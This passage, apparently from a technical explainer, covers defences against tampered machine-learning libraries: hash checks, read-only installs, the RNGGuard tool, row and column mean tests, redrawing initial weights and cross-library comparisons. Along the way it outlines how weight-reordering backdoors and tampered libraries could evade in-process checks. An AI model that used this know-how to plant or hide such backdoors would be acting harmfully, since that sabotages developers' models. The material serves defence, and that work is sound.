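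Read-only libraries address tampering more directly. The developer installs libraries under one account, then browses and trains under a second account that can read the library files but not change them. Malware in the second account needs administrator rights or some other way into the first account before it can edit PyTorch. It could still add a start-up hook to the user's own library folder, but Python's isolated mode ignores that folder.

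A developer can also compare the installed files with known hashes. Every wheel contains a list, called RECORD, of hashes for nearly all its files, and pip stores a copy next to the installed library. Malware that edits a file can edit this copy too, so the developer should take the list from a fresh wheel whose own hash is in the lock file. The developer must also look for files that are not on the list, because a start-up hook may be an extra file that leaves the others unchanged. Python's cached compiled files have no hashes in the list, so it is safest to delete them and let Python create new ones.

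This comparison should be run from a separate, clean system, because a start-up hook in the infected environment would run before the first line of any checking script written in Python. Most people will find it easier to create a new environment from a lock file with hashes before each important training run, which replaces any edited library files with clean ones.

These checks cover different attacks:

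| Check | Upload with a stolen account | Poisoned build | Lookalike name | File altered after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes in a lock file | Stops it, unless the developer locks the malicious release | Stops it, unless the developer locks the malicious release | Only if the list already has the right name | No |
| Waiting period | If someone finds it in time | If someone finds it in time | If someone finds it in time | No |
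| Attestation from the expected publisher | Stops a direct upload | No | If the developer knows the real publisher | No |
| Independent build from source | If the source is clean | If the source is clean | No | No |
| Comparing installed files with a clean wheel | No | No | No | Yes |

### RNGGuard

If a tampered library gets past all of this, the remaining way to catch it is to check the numbers it produces. Machine-learning libraries do little of this checking themselves. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, found no framework that runs its random number generators through a full set of statistical tests. PyTorch has one such test, but it covers a component that none of its machine-learning functions use.

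The RNGGuard tool first analyses a library's source code. It starts from a short list of basic random functions, such as the one that fills a matrix with normally distributed numbers, and finds every function that depends on them. It can then check whether each one calls the right basic function with the right settings. For example, a function for He initialization should draw normally distributed numbers with a variance of 2/fan-in.

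The second part works while the training script runs. The developer imports RNGGuard before PyTorch, and it replaces PyTorch's random functions in memory with guarded versions. In the lighter of its two modes, called static, RNGGuard makes sure the generators have a safe seed and switches to cryptographically secure randomness where differential privacy needs it. In the dynamic mode, it also tests whether samples of 100 numbers fit the expected distribution. For continuous numbers, it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the sample's distribution and the expected one.

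The dynamic mode is slow:

| Training for one epoch | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no RNGGuard | 15 s |
| Ordinary training, static mode | 22 s |
| Ordinary training, dynamic mode | 132 s |
| Training with differential privacy, no RNGGuard | 55 s |
| Training with differential privacy, dynamic mode | 571 s |
| The same, with tests running alongside training | 374 s |
| The same, testing only every tenth sequence | 108 s |

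Most of this time goes into assembling the batches and, with differential privacy, adding noise at every step. The library draws the initial weights only once, so a developer who cared only about those could test them in almost no time. RNGGuard warns the developer if a test result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Even good random numbers therefore cause about one false alarm per hundred tests, and a long run involves many more than a hundred tests.

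Prabhu and colleagues tested RNGGuard against one attack on initial weights, in which a tampered version of He initialization returned uniformly distributed numbers instead of normally distributed ones. Both the source analysis and the statistical test detected it. The attack by Grosse and colleagues is much harder to detect, because it keeps the distribution and changes only the order. A reordering function could draw its numbers in exactly the approved way and move them afterwards. If RNGGuard tests the numbers as they leave the generator, it tests them before they are reordered. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the whole finished matrix would also miss the reordering, because it sorts the numbers first, so the test would have to be applied to a single row or column.

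The source analysis also covers only the code it is given. If an attacker tampers with the wheel but not the public repository, an analysis of the repository will not detect the tampering.

### Row and column means

A simpler check, on the average weight in each row and column, would catch the reordering. The attack fills whole rows or columns with weights of the same sign, so their averages are much too far from zero.

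Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 neurons. With He initialization, the weights have a variance of 2/100 and a standard deviation σ of about 0.141. The mean of n independent weights has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which for a row of 100 is 0.0141. The distance of a row's mean from zero, measured in these units, is

z = (row mean) / (σ/√n)

For independent draws, about 95% of rows have a z between −2 and 2. The matrix has 100 rows and 100 columns, and the chance that any of the 200 row and column means has a z below −4 or above 4 is about one in 80.

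Now let the attacker's code put the smaller half of the weights in the upper 50 rows. The average weight there is about −0.80σ, or −0.113, so a typical upper row has

z = −0.113 / 0.0141 ≈ −8

and a typical lower row has a z of about +8. A single row that far out would occur by chance about once in a thousand trillion draws, and here all 100 rows are affected:

| | Independent draws | After the reordering |
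|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 10,000 weights | Within about 0.003 of zero | Unchanged |
| Standard deviation of all the weights | 0.141 | Unchanged |
| Means of the upper 50 rows | Around 0, give or take 0.014 | Around −0.113 |
| Means of the lower 50 rows | Around 0, give or take 0.014 | Around +0.113 |
| Column means | Around 0, give or take 0.014 | Around 0, give or take 0.009 |

The column means are slightly too close to zero, because every column now contains 50 small weights and 50 large ones. In the second matrix of each pair, the attack fills columns instead of rows, so the column means stand out more than the row means. The developer therefore has to check both.

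The developer can calculate σ from the matrix itself, without knowing which recipe the library uses, because the reordering does not change the overall standard deviation. With PyTorch's default uniform distribution, the z-values would be about 8.7 instead of 8.

The weaker versions of the attack are no harder to detect. The shift attack rearranges columns without changing their contents, so their means stay just as extreme. In a soft knockout with r = 0.2, the upper 20 rows would have a z of about −14 and the other 80 about +3.5.

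The signal is weaker in small layers because z grows with √n. For the first layer of the clothing classifier, z is about 22, but for a 3 × 3 filter on a colour image it is only 4. Summing z² over all the rows makes the check more sensitive. For 100 independent rows, the total should be about 100, give or take 14, but after the reordering it is about 6,400. In the credit network's first layer, with seven neurons and 14 inputs, the total would be about 56 instead of 7, which is still very unlikely to occur by chance.

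The developer has to run this check before training starts, because training changes the means legitimately. It takes a few lines of code and almost no time to run. No one seems to have published a test of it against the attack, but a version of the attack could hardly keep all the row and column sums normal, because it uses abnormal sums to silence the neurons. An attacker who knew about the check would have to tamper with something else.

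### When the check runs inside the tampered library

A typical script would use PyTorch to calculate these means, and a tampered PyTorch could return a harmless-looking value for the mean of a row of initial weights. Any check that runs in the same process, including RNGGuard, has this weakness. Importing RNGGuard first does not solve the problem if a start-up hook has already run.

The developer can check the initial weights more safely by saving them to a file and analysing them on another machine with a different program. The library still writes that file, and in principle it could save one set of weights and train with another. To rule this out, the developer can load the file into a separately installed library, run the first batch of images through the network and compare the outputs with those from the original library. Small rounding differences are normal, but a different set of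 weights would give completely different outputs.

An attacker would have to anticipate each of these checks and add code to evade it, and the added code would make someone examining the library more likely to notice the attack. Even imperfect checks can therefore make a quiet attack much less attractive.

However, examining the weights more carefully would not help detect some backdoors. The row means would look normal with the frozen-layer backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, and their theorem limits what any other test of the finished network could find.

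### Redrawing the weights and comparing runs

A developer can remove tampered initial weights without having to detect the tampering. A separate program that does not use the machine-learning library draws new random numbers with the right variance and saves them, and the training script loads them in place of the library's initial weights. For the clothing classifier, this means 327,026 numbers and takes well under a second.

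Unlike shuffling, redrawing also defeats the attack on sigmoid networks. It would remove the frozen-layer backdoor too, because the secret list works only with the matrix the attacker generated.

The new numbers still pass through the library before they reach the network. An attacker who expected the redrawing could rearrange the numbers as they load, but would have to alter both the code that loads weights and the code that draws them. Loading the same file into a second library and comparing the first outputs, as before, would reveal the change. Redrawing also does not prevent interference later in training, such as that from the runtime extension built by Rahaman and colleagues.

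A developer can check a library for tampering by looking at its results. A quick run on a known benchmark such as Fashion-MNIST would reveal severe damage. The developer can also train their own network with two different libraries, such as PyTorch and JAX, using the same data and initial weights, and compare the results. Comparing two copies of the same PyTorch wheel would not be enough, since both might contain the same tampering.

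Smaller effects take more runs to detect. The runtime extension lowered accuracy by an average of 1.42 percentage points, and seemingly identical runs can differ by up to 2%, so one run with each library is weak evidence. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 · √(2/5), or about 0.44 points. A drop of 1.42 points would be about three times that, enough to justify a closer look at the library. Ten runs take less than two hours for a network that trains in ten minutes, but when training takes a month on a large cluster, hardly anyone will pay for ten runs to check a library they have no particular reason to doubt.
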